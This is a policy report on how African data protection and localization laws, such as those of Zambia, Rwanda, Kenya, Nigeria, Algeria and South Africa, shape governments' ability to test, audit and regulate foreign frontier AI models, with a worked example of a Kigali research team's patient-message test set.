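# How African data localization and data protection rules affect the oversight of frontier AI

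## Frontier models used in Africa and the means of overseeing them

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the highest capability available at the time. Companies in the United States and China build almost all frontier models, and people in Africa mostly use them over the internet, on servers that those companies own or rent. An African government that wants to oversee such a model has to deal with developers, servers and records in other countries.

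Most governments already have one legal tool, data protection law, which governs how organizations may collect, use, store and transfer personal data. A public body, the data protection authority, enforces it. Some states add data localization, a legal duty to store or process certain data, or keep a copy of it, inside the country. TechCabal's *Why African countries are using data protection laws as backdoor* (2026) dates the first wave of these laws to 2010 to 2018, before any chatbot had a mass audience. Whether these laws help or hinder a state that wants to test and govern foreign models depends partly on how a model reaches its users, because that determines who holds which data.

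### How a model reaches its users

A model's weights are the learned numbers that determine its behavior. Whoever holds them can run, copy and alter the model and inspect its internals, while everyone else can only send it inputs and read its outputs.

The simplest way to use a frontier model in Africa is through a consumer app such as ChatGPT. When a user in Accra types a question, the app sends it to OpenAI's systems, where the model produces an answer, and the company keeps a record of the conversation under its own retention rules. *Toward an African Agenda for AI Safety* (Segun, Adams and colleagues, 2025) recounts that, around Ghana's last presidential election, OpenAI banned the accounts of a self-described youth organization that had used ChatGPT to write comments on its own social media posts. To link the comments to those accounts, OpenAI presumably needed logs showing which account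 generated which text, and no Ghanaian authority routinely holds such logs.

Software developers use a second route, the programming interface, which lets their own programs send inputs to the model and receive outputs. The weights stay where they were, but a local firm can keep a copy of everything it sends and receives, so a second set of records may exist within reach of a local court.

Many people unknowingly use frontier models through deployers, which are organizations that build someone else's model into a product or service. For example, a bank's chat assistant may send a customer's question and parts of the customer's file to a model abroad. The data is then held in two countries under two sets of rules, but only the bank has a local license that could be revoked.

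The fourth route is to download an open-weight model, which is one whose weights are available to anyone. A university or ministry with suitable machines can run it without contacting the developer again, and the data and logs stay with whoever runs it. The state can therefore inspect the model, but it can no longer control its use through the developer, who cannot see misuse or ban an account.

| Route | Weights | User's data | Logs |
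|---|---|---|---|
| Consumer app | Developer's servers, usually abroad | With the developer | With the developer |
| Programming interface | Developer's or cloud provider's servers | Passes through the local firm to the supplier | With the supplier; the local firm may keep its own |
| Local deployer's product | Usually the supplier's servers | Split between deployer and supplier | Split in the same way |
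| Downloaded weights | On the machine of whoever runs the model | On the same machine | On the same machine, if the operator keeps any |

A database in an African data center may satisfy a storage rule while a foreign firm still runs the servers. Segun and colleagues describe Huawei's plan to invest $430 million in African data centers, Alibaba's cloud services in South Africa, and Microsoft's cloud partnership with the company G42. A foreign firm also runs the servers when a local company uses a downloadable model rented from a foreign cloud, so for oversight this is equivalent to using a model through a programming interface.

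### Access, evaluation and audit

Query access means being able to send a model inputs and read its outputs. Anyone with an account has it, including regulators. Internal access means being able to inspect a model's weights, training records, logs or unreleased versions. Downloading an open-weight model provides its weights but not its training records, logs or unreleased versions.

Query access is enough for many evaluations. An evaluation is a structured test of what a model can do or how safely it behaves. For example, a clinician might grade a model's answers to a thousand medical questions in Hausa. An audit examines a system, its records and its maker's conduct against a stated standard, and it usually requires documents that can't be obtained by querying the model. TechCabal cites a 2025 study of ten credit-scoring algorithms, none of them frontier models, in Nigeria, Kenya and South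 Africa. At one Nigerian lender, women's loan approval rate was 23% lower than men's, although their repayment record was 17% better. A tester with query access might have found the gap in approvals, but comparing it with repayment required the lender's records.

### What a state needs

Overseeing a foreign model requires six things. Data law directly affects one of them, legal power. It partly affects access, test material and leverage, and hardly affects computing capacity or staff.

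1. Legal power is the authority to demand information, inspect, order changes and punish. Data protection law confers it wherever a model processes personal data. A model that helps someone write malicious software may involve nobody's personal data at all, and there the law has little to hold on to.

2. Access may be query access or internal access. Data law can oblige a company to produce documents, among them an impact assessment, which is a written analysis of risks to people that the law requires before some kinds of data processing. Such papers describe a system. They do not put its weights in front of a tester.

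3. Test material means questions, expected answers and realistic cases in the languages and settings where people use the model. Records of actual patients or callers make some of the best cases, and they are personal data. A strict rule can preserve them for testers at home or keep them from the laboratory abroad that would have run the test.

4. Computing capacity is the specialized hardware that runs a large model many thousands of times. Someone else supplies it when the tester has query access; a tester with downloaded weights must find it. A storage duty may attract a data center, but storing records and running a frontier model call for different machines.

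5. Skilled staff design the tests and interpret the results. Segun and colleagues found no dedicated AI safety institute, a government body that evaluates advanced models or develops methods for doing so, anywhere in Africa in 2025. Mercy King'Ori, who leads the African work of the Future of Privacy Forum, a privacy organization, told TechCabal that most of the continent's data regulators are institutionally "still quite young". Data law can help a little through money. A Kenyan policy brief, described by Naliaka (2026), in *Stakeholders urge ratification of Malabo Convention for effective digital governance in Kenya*, proposes that the country's authority keep a share of the fines and registration fees it collects.

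6. Leverage is whatever makes a supplier prefer cooperation to refusal or departure. Penalties are part of it. Djibouti's 2025 law allows fines of up to 5% of a company's global annual turnover and the Gambia's up to 4%, according to Okorie (2026), in *From Coverage to Depth*. Those are enormous sums on paper for an AI developer. Collecting them from a company with no office or assets in the country is another matter, and a small market gives the company little reason to stay and pay.

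### The continental instruments

Localization is easily confused with transfer conditions, which are weaker rules that an organization must meet before data leaves the country, such as obtaining consent or the regulator's approval. Togo already has a transfer condition requiring prior authorization to send data outside ECOWAS, the West African bloc, and its regulator has now presented a plan to host sensitive government data at home or in a trusted African country, as allAfrica's *Afrique de l'Ouest* (2026) reports. The plan leans toward localization, but only loosely, because it would allow the data to be hosted in another African country.

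The African Union adopted its Convention on Cyber Security and Personal Data Protection, usually called the Malabo Convention, in Malabo, Equatorial Guinea, in 2014. It requires its parties to set up data protection authorities. Its transfer rule also sets conditions for sending personal data abroad but does not require the data to be stored locally. According to Digital Policy Alert's *African Union adopted Convention on Cyber Security and Personal Data Protection*, personal data may go to a country outside the African Union if that country protects it adequately or, failing that, if the sender gets the national authority's permission.

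The Malabo Convention took nine years to enter into force, and few states have ratified it. The African Union's official list (2024) shows 16 ratifications among 55 member states. Chatham House's *The AU can help African countries adopt the UN cybercrime convention* (2025) gives the same number more than a year later, and attributes the slow uptake to the text merging electronic transactions, data protection and cybersecurity, which most African countries regulate separately. Youth Democracy Cohort's campaign page, *The Malabo Convention* (2026), gives 20, which would require four ratifications in quick succession. The official list is stronger evidence, although it is older.

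The convention does not bind several of the countries whose markets a foreign supplier would most notice losing, and this matters more than the total number of ratifications. On the 2024 list, Nigeria and South Africa had signed but not ratified it, while Kenya and Egypt had done neither. Naliaka writes that Kenya's Cabinet approved the treaty in 2025, but that parliament had still not approved it in September 2026. Even if these countries ratified it, the convention would add little for AI because, as the Youth Democracy Cohort points out, it has no mechanism to monitor compliance and does not require algorithmic transparency.

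The second instrument, the AU Data Policy Framework, is a set of recommendations that the union's Executive Council endorsed in February 2022. The African Union (2022) urges members to ratify Malabo, fund independent data protection authorities and let data flow across the continent under common safeguards. It also speaks of preserving states' sovereignty, and concedes that African states have largely been "standard takers" in global rule-making. Free data flow and sovereignty can conflict, and national governments decide which prevails. *Cross-border data flows in Africa* (Musoni, Karkare and Teevan, 2024) found that national agendas, such as those of Senegal, Nigeria and Mozambique, did not align with the continental strategy.

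### How many countries have a law, and a regulator

About 45 African countries have a data protection law, and slightly fewer than 40 have a working authority. CIPIT, a technology law center at Strathmore University in Nairobi, counted 44 laws and 37 operational authorities in April 2026 for its dashboard, *Data Governance Across Africa* (2026). The payments company Yellow Card counted 45 and 39 as of December 2025, in the 2026 report that Okorie summarizes.

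The subtotals on CIPIT's dashboard do not match its totals. The dashboard covers 54 states and counts 44 with a general data protection law, which leaves ten without one, but it lists only seven. It also lists "a further 17" states without fully operational authorities. Since 37 states have such authorities, the 17 are all the remaining states, including those without a law, so they cannot be a further group. The seven may be a mislabeled count of states that have a law but no fully operational authority, since 44 minus 37 is seven.

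Even that subtraction assumes that every country with a data protection authority also has a data protection law. Tech Hive Advisory's *Bimonthly Update on Privacy in Africa (January & February 2026)* (2026) lists Mozambique among the countries whose data protection law is still pending, but also reports a new online service from Mozambique's data protection authority. Comoros, by contrast, passed a law in 2021 but had not constituted its authority by mid-2025, according to Tech Hive Advisory's *Bimonthly Update on Privacy in Africa (May* (2025).

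Counts also differ because they use different lists of countries and different dates. The African Union has 55 members, including the Sahrawi Republic in Western Sahara, which a list of 54 probably omits. Burundi's National Assembly adopted a law in January 2026. Liberia's president has since signed one, as allAfrica's *Liberia* (2026) reported in August, so the April figures are out of date. Sierra Leone had a bill before parliament in November.

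The number of African countries with data protection laws also depends on which laws qualify. The rights group Paradigm Initiative, in Techeconomy's *Paradigm Initiative Calls Out African Countries Yet to Enact Data Protection Laws* (2026), names eleven places with no law or no robust one. Subtracting them from 55 leaves 44, or 45 if one weak statute is counted. Two of the eleven, Mozambique and Namibia, ratified the Malabo Convention in 2019.

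Yellow Card's series shows how much definitions can matter. Its previous report counted 39 laws and 34 authorities, according to TechTrendsKE's *39 African Nations Enact Data Laws, 34 Form Regulators* (2025). That is six fewer laws than at the end of 2025, yet Paradigm Initiative names only Djibouti and the Gambia as having enacted one that year. The rest of the increase probably reflects different counting dates, or laws that the company had previously missed or excluded. The term "operational" is just as loosely defined. Okorie writes that Djibouti's new code set up a data protection commission with power to inspect and fine, but Tech Hive Advisory's *Bimonthly Update on Privacy in Africa (September-October 2025)* (2025) recorded the commission as not yet established.

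### Two opposed claims

One view holds that data rules give African states leverage over foreign suppliers, because suppliers need personal data to do business and a state that controls the terms for using that data can attach conditions about the model. Brookings (2024) called data governance "a viable pathway toward regulating AI" because most African countries already had data protection rules to build on. The Future of Privacy Forum's analysts, whose study of seven countries TechCabal reports, see governments using a "backdoor" by writing AI duties into data protection law instead of waiting for a separate AI act. Angola's draft revision, the most explicit, would require companies to explain the logic of automated decisions and allow people to challenge them.

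The opposing view is that the same rules fragment the continent and obstruct testing. Under the rule that allAfrica describes, a Togolese hospital that wanted to share patient conversations with a team evaluating a medical chatbot would need prior authorization to send them to Nairobi, but not to Lagos, which is inside ECOWAS. A team that wanted comparable records from ten countries could face ten such rules and, in places, no working regulator to grant permission. Regional blocs have done little to reduce these differences; Future of Privacy Forum's *Africa’s Data Protection Reforms* calls their influence on national laws "historically minimal". Health data may become easier to share, because African Union states validated a common framework for it in October 2026, according to allAfrica's *AU Member States Validate African Continental Health Data Governance Framework* (2026). The framework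 still has to pass through the union's policy process.

Both claims go further than the evidence usually offered for them. The first relies on statutes and drafts, which show what a government may demand. Better evidence would be a case in which a regulator used data law to get something from a model developer that the developer would otherwise have withheld. The second relies on studies of trade and data flows. TechCabal's worry about a "patchwork", for instance, concerns cross-border commerce, and applying it to model testing would require an example of an evaluation that a data rule stopped, delayed or reduced in scope. Both claims could also be right, but in different settings. A rule that binds a local bank using a foreign model may have no effect on a consumer app and still hinder the use of a shared test set.

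Data law may also matter less than either side supposes. Segun and colleagues found any concrete activity on AI safety, accuracy or reliability in only 26.8% of the states measured. In the others, there would have been little testing for a data rule to help or obstruct.

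## Where data must be stored and when it may leave the country

Nigeria, Kenya, Rwanda, Zambia, Algeria and South Africa all allow some personal data to leave the country, but their storage rules differ. Zambia and Rwanda require all personal data to be stored domestically by default. Kenya requires this for data processed for certain purposes, and Algeria and Nigeria require it for certain industries. South Africa's general data protection act has no such requirement.

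### Six national rules

| Country | Data that must stay at home | Is a local copy enough? | Who approves a transfer | Form of the rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zambia | All personal data, unless a minister exempts a category; never sensitive data | No, processing must also happen at home | The commissioner or the minister, usually with the person's consent | Act |
| Rwanda | All personal data, unless the holder has a certificate | No, storage abroad needs the certificate | The cybersecurity authority; the text also allows consent or necessity | Act |
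| Kenya | Data for "strategic" purposes, including health care | Yes | Usually the sender, who must be able to justify it to the commissioner | Act and regulations |
| Algeria | Data held by public cloud operators; online shops' websites | Probably not | The data protection authority, with exceptions | Act; regulator's decision for cloud services |
| Nigeria | Payment data; other data by sector | Doubtful for payment data | Usually the sender, under the act's conditions | Act for transfers; circular for payments; policy for government cloud |
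| South Africa | None under the general act | Does not arise | Usually the sender; the regulator in some sensitive cases | Act |

Zambia's law has the strictest wording. Section 70 of the Parliament of Zambia's *Data Protection Act, 2021* (2021) requires organizations to process and store personal data on a server in the country. A minister may exempt some categories, but not sensitive data, which includes anything about a person's physical or mental health. But section 71 allows sensitive data to be transferred abroad if the person explicitly consents. Perhaps the two sections together mean that a copy may leave Zambia if the original stays. Even then, a model hosted abroad would process a patient's data outside Zambia when it answered their question, so a hospital that relied on consent alone would risk breaching section 70.

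Rwanda has separate rules for storing personal data and sending it abroad. Under Article 50 of *Rwanda's law on the protection of personal data and privacy*, personal data must be stored in Rwanda unless the holder has a certificate to store it elsewhere. The country's cybersecurity authority, which also supervises data protection, issues the certificate. Article 48 lists three grounds for sending data abroad: the same authority's authorization, the person's consent, or a necessity such as performing a contract or protecting someone's life. An organization with a lawful ground for sending data abroad therefore still needs a certificate to store it there.

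It is unclear whether the three grounds are alternatives. An earlier alert from the consultancy PwC presented them that way, which fits the wording of the article. But PwC's *Why data protection in Rwanda goes beyond registration* (2026) says organizations need both authorization and consent. The later advice may reflect how the authority now applies the law, and a cautious organization would plan to obtain both.

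Kenya's storage duty covers data that an organization processes for a "strategic interest of the state". The Office of the Data Protection Commissioner's *Guidance Note on Cross Border Data Transfer* (2026) lists these purposes: civil registration, elections, public finance, protected computer systems, early and basic education, and primary and secondary health care. An organization can meet the duty by keeping one "serving copy" in a Kenyan data center. In the note's example, a hospital runs its patient records on servers abroad and complies by keeping an accurate, current copy in Kenya.

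A Kenyan organization needs one of four grounds to export personal data: appropriate safeguards such as a binding contract, a decision by the Data Commissioner that the destination protects data adequately, necessity, or consent. Exporting health data requires both explicit consent and confirmed safeguards. The organization usually judges for itself whether a ground applies, but must be ready to show the commissioner its safeguards and transfer records.

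Algeria's general rule on data transfers is in Law 18-07, a 2018 statute. According to the law firm CMS, it allows a transfer only if the data protection authority authorizes it and the receiving state protects the data sufficiently. It makes exceptions, including for express consent and for diagnosing or treating illness, but no transfer may endanger public security or the state's vital interests. The law firm Gide reports that the authority has been fully operational since August 2023 and has published its first decisions.

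CIPESA's *Which Way for Data Localisation in Africa?*, a 2022 review by a Ugandan digital rights group, cites a 2017 decision by the regulator that requires public cloud operators to keep their infrastructure and data in Algeria. A 2018 law requires local online shops to host their websites there.

Law 25-11 of July 2025 amended Algeria's 2018 statute, but it probably changed less for ordinary transfers than some summaries suggest. CMS writes that the authority must now assess a foreign state's protection before a transfer, and that the recipient generally needs the sender's consent to pass the data on. These requirements appear to be meant for police and criminal justice data. Boutemedjet (2025), in *Comparing Algeria's Personal Data Transfer Rules with general data protection regulation*, calls the 2018 rules the general regime and the 2025 rules a special one. Digital Policy Alert's *Law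 no. 25-11 on data protection* links the new conditions to preventing, investigating and prosecuting crime. If that is right, a hospital or university still follows the 2018 transfer rules. TechCabal says Law 25-11 created a data classification system, but CMS's account of the law's data protection provisions does not mention one.

No single law requires all data to stay in Nigeria, contrary to what the legal publisher Chambers calls a persistent misconception. The Nigeria Data Protection Act 2023 allows transfers abroad if the data remains adequately protected, for example through a contract, and a 2025 directive explains how to comply. Requirements to store data locally come from sector regulators. In June 2026 the central bank issued a circular requiring payment firms to store and manage domestically the payment transaction data generated in Nigeria, with full compliance due from January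 1, 2027. A bank whose chat assistant passes payment records to a foreign model would have to comply with both the circular and the act. For government data, a 2019 cloud policy and newer technical guidance favor keeping the more sensitive files in Nigeria.

South Africa's Protection of Personal Information Act of 2013 sets conditions for transferring personal data abroad but does not require local storage. A sender may export the data if a law, a contract or binding company rules hold the recipient to adequate protection, or if the person the data describes consents. The sender needs the regulator's prior authorization to export health data and some other sensitive categories to a country that lacks adequate protection.

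*Cross-Border Data Flows and Digital Trade Integration in Africa* (Abdulquadir, 2026) compares South Africa with Nigeria and Kenya and finds few deep legal conflicts. It concludes that the countries' differences mostly reflect institutional capacity, regulatory methods and the order in which each has put its rules into effect. It does not cover Zambia or Rwanda, where the duty to store data at home is a much larger obstacle.

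### What localization puts within a regulator's reach

Localization changes where a record is physically stored, but a state can have legal authority over a record without any server at home. Rwanda's *Law relating to the protection of personal data and privacy* (Official Gazette, 2021) applies to organizations with no presence in the country if they process the data of people located there. As with fines, it is difficult to enforce an order against a company that is entirely abroad.

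Suppose a chatbot in a Kenyan clinic gives a patient dangerous advice. If the clinic keeps the conversation on a server in Nairobi, an investigator with the right order can read it. If only the developer has the log, the investigator needs help from the developer or from a foreign authority. Kenya's Office of the Data Protection Commissioner warns that cooperation between national regulators is often slow or limited by legal differences.

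Even a local copy may leave out important information. A hospital could keep its patient file in Kenya without recording which version of the model answered or what hidden instructions the chatbot's maker had given it. A copy is also of little use if it is encrypted and only the foreign supplier has the key.

Localization rules for patient files or payment data do not require a developer to keep a model's weights, training records or its own safety test results in the country, because these are the developer's technical and business records. Some of the training text may be about Kenyans or Rwandans, but a regulator could not tell from a local copy how the developer selected that text or what the model learned from it. Localization also does not affect query access, which a regulator has wherever the users' data is stored.

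Local storage requirements work best against companies that need a local license. In 2017, according to CIPESA, Rwanda's utilities regulator fined the telecom operator MTN Rwanda 7.03 billion francs, about $8.2 million, after the company failed to move its data center from Uganda. The regulator could also have suspended or revoked the company's license. It has no such power over an AI developer that reaches Rwandans only through an app. CIPESA found few other cases of enforcement in Africa.

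### A test set in Kigali

Suppose a research team in Kigali has 5,000 messages that patients sent to a clinic's advice line, mostly in Kinyarwanda. The team wants to test how well a model hosted in the United States answers them. Rwandan law treats information about health status as sensitive personal data. Submitting the messages as prompts sends them abroad, and the developer also stores them abroad if it keeps logs. The team must therefore consider both the transfer rule and the storage rule.

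The team would be unwise to rely on the argument that sending data to a model host falls outside Article 48's transfer rule. The article covers transfers to a "third party", and the law's definition of that term excludes data processors, companies that handle data on someone else's behalf. A host that only follows the team's instructions might qualify as a processor, but PwC treats everyday use of foreign services such as Workday and Microsoft Teams as a transfer that needs authorization.

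The team also needs a legal basis for using the messages in research. According to DLA Piper's *Data Protection in Rwanda*, authorization from the relevant institution can provide one. The team then has five options for the test.

The first is consent. Patients must give it freely, for a specified purpose and after learning the consequences, and they can withdraw it later. They may consent orally, so the clinic could telephone them, but some will have changed numbers and others will refuse. If the team obtained consent for 60% of the messages, it would have 3,000 left, and these might underrepresent the poorest or sickest patients. Messages about children under 16 generally need consent from whoever has parental responsibility. Even with consent, the storage rule still applies, so the team would need a certificate unless the developer kept no copy.

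The second option is to get the authority's approval, for which the team would have to prove that it has safeguards and sign a written contract with the developer. The authority issued standard clauses for such contracts in February 2024, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Adopted DPO Standard Contractual Clauses for Personal Data Transfer Outside Rwanda*. A large developer may not be willing to sign them for a small research team. According to PwC, a transfer authorization covers only the recipients, purposes and countries in the application, and a hosting authorization names each platform. A team that wanted to compare models from five developers would have to list all five and apply again to add a sixth, which is a burden when developers release new models every few months.

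PwC also reports that the authority requires organizations to anonymize data before they transfer it. If so, even with approval, the team could not send the messages as patients wrote them. It would still have to remove the patients' identities, which is the third option.

Replacing each name with a code is not enough. Rwandan law calls this pseudonymization if someone could still identify the patient using information kept elsewhere, and it defines personal data to include data about people who can be identified indirectly. Free text is hard to clean because a village, a job and a rare illness may together identify someone. Software could remove the obvious details and a Kinyarwanda speaker could check the rest, but if they missed something in 1% of the messages, 50 patients could still be identified. Removing more detail lowers the risk but can spoil the test. For example, a model might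 need the patient's age or recent travel history to recognize malaria.

The fourth option is to write new prompts. Clinicians could read the real messages inside Rwanda, note what patients ask about and how they phrase it, and then write messages about fictional people. If the writers copy no one's details, the new set contains no personal data, and neither the transfer rule nor the storage rule applies. The team could then test any number of hosted models and share the set with anyone. However, the invented messages may be too tidy. Real patients misspell words, mix languages and leave out the most important symptom, and a model may handle these messages worst.

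The fifth option is to download an open-weight model and run it on a machine in Kigali, so the real messages never leave the country. This is the right test if the clinic plans to use that model, but it does not show how a different model hosted abroad would perform. It also requires suitable hardware.

The team could combine the last two options by running both the real and the invented messages through the open-weight model in Kigali and comparing the scores. If the scores were close, the team would have some reason to trust the invented set when testing hosted models. If the model did much worse on the real messages, the clinicians could look at its mistakes and write harder prompts. The comparison would not prove that a hosted model behaves the same way, but it would let the team learn from the real messages without exporting them. Rwanda's rules do not prevent the test, but they make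 its most realistic version slow and uncertain.

### Reusing the set in Nairobi and beyond

If a team in Nairobi also wanted to use the real messages, and the authorization covered only the American developer, the Kigali team would have to apply again. Sending the messages from Nairobi to the American model would also count as an export from Kenya. Because the messages contain health data, the Nairobi team would need the patients' explicit consent as well as confirmed safeguards. The patients are in Rwanda, and only the Kigali clinic knows how to reach them.

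Sending data in the other direction is no easier. If the Nairobi team sent Kenyan patients' messages to Kigali, Rwanda's ratification of the Malabo Convention would count in favor of the transfer, but the Kenyan commissioner could still find the safeguards inadequate. To pass the messages to a model developer, the Kigali team would need Nairobi's specific written permission, an assessment of how well the messages would be protected in the developer's country, and a contract that binds the developer to the same terms.

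The Office of the Data Protection Commissioner also prohibits recipients from passing data on for their own purposes, including analytics and product improvement. This would stop the Kigali team from giving the messages to a developer to improve its model. But it might also stop the team from running its test, since the test is arguably one of the team's own purposes.

The number of such arrangements grows quickly as more countries take part. Each of ten countries can send data to nine others, which makes 10 × 9 = 90 one-way transfer relations. Each direction counts separately because Rwandan law governs data leaving Rwanda and Kenyan law governs data leaving Kenya. An eleventh country would add 20 more relations. Under one common standard, each country would need only one approval, so ten countries would need ten and an eleventh would add one.

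Few African regulators have approved other African countries as destinations for data. CIPESA found that Morocco's 2015 list of 32 countries with sufficient protection included no African country. Tunisia's 2018 list of 49 included five: Algeria, Mauritania, Mauritius, Morocco and Senegal. A contract can take the place of approval, but *A case for continental cooperation* (Wanjiku and Khaoma, 2024) points out that without a regional standard, each country needs a separate contract with different clauses. The paper argues that these differences can lead to localization even where no law requires it, because senders keep data in the country when they cannot establish that the recipient will protect it.

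A well-designed project would need fewer than the maximum of ninety relations. If nine countries sent their data to one testing center in the tenth, there would be nine. If every country kept its own messages, ran the same test and shared only the scores, no personal data would have to move between African countries. Each team would still export data whenever it sent real messages to a model hosted abroad.

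### The arguments over localization

CIPESA found that virtually all the African countries with data localization requirements had adopted them without clearly explaining why. However, it defines localization broadly and counts many laws that only require authorization for a transfer. Global Relay's *Crossborder data flows in Africa* puts the number of countries with explicit or sector-specific localization at ten or more. When a government has given no reason for a rule, it is hard to say whether the rule has worked. Nigeria's payment rule is easier to judge than most because, as Chambers describes it, the rule is meant to make payment systems resilient and keep them under close supervision.

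Supporters of data localization first appeal to sovereignty. Global Relay reports that governments fear foreign surveillance of data stored abroad, and that many people see Africa as "data-rich but value-poor" because global platforms take most of the benefit. On this view, keeping data at home makes it subject to local courts and gives the country bargaining power. But a foreign company can comply with a storage rule and keep providing its service without giving up any control of the model. Mercy King'Ori of the Future of Privacy Forum defends a narrower version of the sovereignty argument, telling TechCabal that sovereignty means identifying certain data that should stay within borders for legal reasons.

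The argument for local storage most relevant to AI oversight is that it preserves evidence for investigations. A regulator looking into harmful advice or a fraud needs to see the conversation, and a company abroad may delete it or decline to hand it over. When the deployer is local, such as a bank or a clinic, a government could get the same evidence by requiring it to keep logs and produce them on request, without restricting where else the data goes. This would not work for a consumer app, where the developer has the only log. A localization duty would formally cover that log, but enforcing it against a developer abroad would be just as hard as making the developer hand the log over.

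The main objection to local storage is that it also makes data easier for the state's own security agencies to reach. In July 2018 Ugandan security agents entered MTN Uganda's data center without a warrant or court order and reportedly took confidential data, including call records. CIPESA cites the raid as an example of what critics fear, and suggests that easier surveillance may be an unstated reason for localization. Chatbot logs could reveal much more than call records, because people ask chatbots about their health, politics and relationships.

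Supporters of localization can answer that African citizens have no control over foreign agencies that might access data stored abroad, while a local court can restrain a local agency. That protection depends on the quality of the courts and on whether cases reach them, and the agents in Uganda did not go to court. In 2019 the African Commission on Human and Peoples' Rights declared that states should not adopt localization requirements unless they are justifiable and compatible with human rights law. A rule adopted without a stated reason would be hard to justify under that standard.

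Supporters also say that local storage makes data more secure. Wanjiku and Khaoma argue that security depends on the technical and organizational protections around the data, not on where it is stored. They add that keeping all data in one territory makes threats harder to detect, because security tools look for suspicious patterns across many countries.

Another objection to localization is its cost. Global Relay notes that data centers need large investments and reliable electricity, which many African countries lack, and that strict rules can raise costs for local businesses. CIPESA accepts that localization could encourage investment and innovation, but only with the right incentives and skills.

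For joint research, the most important difference is whether a law requires a copy of the data to stay in the country or requires every copy to stay there. Kenya's serving-copy rule preserves evidence for a local investigator and does not by itself stop a hospital from sharing its data with a foreign testing team. Zambia's rule on sensitive data preserves the same evidence but may also prevent the sharing. A government that wanted records for investigations could therefore choose the Kenyan approach and lose little, although the local copy would still need protection from the state's own agencies. Kenya's consent and safeguard requirements for health data would still apply, and in the Nairobi example these were a harder obstacle than the storage rule.

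## What national laws let regulators demand from AI suppliers

Even if a storage rule keeps a chat log on a server in Nairobi, an investigator needs legal power to access it. African data protection laws grant several such powers, but most are far more effective against a hospital or bank that uses an AI model than against the company that built the model. The reforms now under discussion would only partly change this.

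### Powers in existing data protection laws

An impact assessment gives a regulator the earliest view of a system. If a clinic's chatbot later harms a patient, the assessment shows which risks the clinic had foreseen. Botswana's 2018 act did not require impact assessments, according to the Future of Privacy Forum, but its 2024 replacement does. Seychelles added the requirement in 2023.

Many laws also limit automated decisions. Most African versions copy Article 22 of the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation, which protects people from fully automated decisions that have legal or similarly serious effects on them. A lender that lets a model reject loan applications falls under such a rule. A clinic's chatbot that advises a patient to rest at home may not, because the patient decides what to do. A lender might also try to avoid the rule by having an employee approve each rejection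 after only a brief look.

Laws that limit automated decisions often also require organizations to explain them, but the strength of this duty varies. Ghana's 2012 act only requires an organization to notify people when a decision involves automation. Even a strong duty reveals less about a decision made with a frontier model than about one made with a traditional credit score. A lender using a frontier model can disclose the applicant information and instructions it entered, but it cannot see how the model's weights turned that information into a rejection, and the developer can only partly reconstruct this.

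Organizations register with the data protection authority by stating who they are and what personal data they handle, so the authority knows whom to inspect. A hospital's entry might reveal that it sends patients' questions to an American company.

After an inspection, the authority can order changes. *An assessment of the enforcement mechanisms in African data protection laws* (Raji, Wilder and colleagues, 2025) quotes Malawi's 2024 act, which lets the authority order a company to stop an activity, compensate the people it harmed, account for its profits or pay a penalty. A stop order is effective against a hospital, which can switch off its chatbot the same day. A developer abroad could comply only by filtering out Malawians' data or blocking the country, and it might ignore the order.

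Some laws claim authority over companies abroad. Nigeria's act covers any organization that processes the personal data of someone in Nigeria, even if the organization is neither domiciled nor operating there. That includes the developer of a chatbot app with users in Nigeria. The Mauritian act is narrower. It covers a foreign company only if the company uses equipment in Mauritius to process data, and it requires such a company to name a local representative. A developer whose servers are all in the United States could argue that the act does not cover it, unless customers' phones count as equipment it uses.

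### Twenty laws compared

Raji and colleagues read the data protection laws of 20 African countries, choosing laws that had an English version online in March 2024. Three of the researchers separately coded each law for the powers and penalties it contains.

| Provision | Laws that have it | Laws the researchers could not settle |
|---|---|---|
| A data protection authority | 20 | 0 |
| Registration with, or notification of, the authority | 20 | 0 |
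| Fines | 20 | 0 |
| Criminal penalties | 20 | 0 |
| Administrative sanctions, such as stop orders | 17 (85%) | 3 |
| A person's right to sue for damages | 13 (65%) | 3 |
| Reach over organizations abroad | 11 (55%) | 6 |
| Periodic compliance audits | 10 (50%) | 1 |

The laws are hard to read consistently. The three coders' agreement was first 0.35, on a scale where 0 is chance-level agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. It rose to 0.77 after they agreed to count only explicit wording and discussed their differences.

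Some of the entries are probably wrong or out of date. The Future of Privacy Forum writes that Seychelles abandoned registration in its 2023 act, which would make the count for registration 19 at most. In Nigeria, Malawi and Somalia, only organizations "of major importance" or significance have to register. Raji and colleagues list Ghana's 2012 act among those that apply abroad, but the Future of Privacy Forum says it did not extend to foreign companies offering goods or services in Ghana. They could both be right if the act, like the Mauritian one, applies to foreign companies only when they have some local connection. Raji and colleagues could not settle whether Rwanda's law applies abroad, but its official text shows that it does.

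A regulator overseeing a foreign developer would want both authority that extends abroad and the power to audit. According to the researchers' lists, only six of the 20 laws explicitly provide both: those of Eswatini, Kenya, Lesotho, Mauritius, Nigeria and Somalia. South Africa's may be a seventh, since it applies abroad, but the researchers could not determine whether it provides for audits. The study counted only periodic audits, so laws without an audit clause may still allow inspections after a complaint. It also left out regulations made under the acts.

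None of this shows how often authorities use their powers. Raji and colleagues came across no criminal prosecutions for breaking any of the 20 laws. They also note that a registration duty is hard to enforce against a company abroad, because the authority must first discover that the company is handling local residents' data.

### Reforms that write AI into data protection law

In March 2025, Angola's regulator published for comment a draft revision of the country's 2011 data protection law that includes a section on AI. Under the draft, people could ask for clear information about an AI system's characteristics, request an explanation of its decisions or predictions, and demand that a human take part. Lenders would need consent to process credit data and would have to explain the algorithm and criteria behind a decision. Another article would require "entities involved in AI systems" to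 prevent discrimination and develop ways to explain their systems, a phrase broad enough to include a model's developer as well as the bank that uses it.

The draft also gives companies a way to withhold details, because a company asked about the criteria for an automated decision must give sufficient information while respecting trade and industrial secrets. A bank could probably meet that standard by listing the facts it considered, but a developer could argue that its training methods are secret, and the Angolan regulator would have trouble checking that claim without seeing the records.

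Angola's proposed rule on scraping, the automated copying of material from websites, bears more directly on how developers build frontier models. It would make it a crime to scrape, copy or transfer personal data for any purpose without legal authorization or the person's consent, and would double the penalty if the offender sought financial gain or the data was sensitive. Frontier models are trained largely on text from the web, which includes a great deal about identifiable people, so the rule, read literally, could apply to almost every frontier developer. But it would not require anyone to disclose training data, so a prosecutor would first have to prove that a particular model was trained on a particular Angolan's data. The rule might also apply to a university team in Luanda that collected public posts in Kimbundu to test a model, and that team would be much easier to prosecute than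 the developer.

Ghana's Data Protection Bill, 2025, is broader and would cover any emerging technology that processes personal data. It was open for comment until late November of that year. Automated decisions would have to be explainable, open to challenge and subject to human oversight, and organizations making them would have to use privacy-enhancing technologies.

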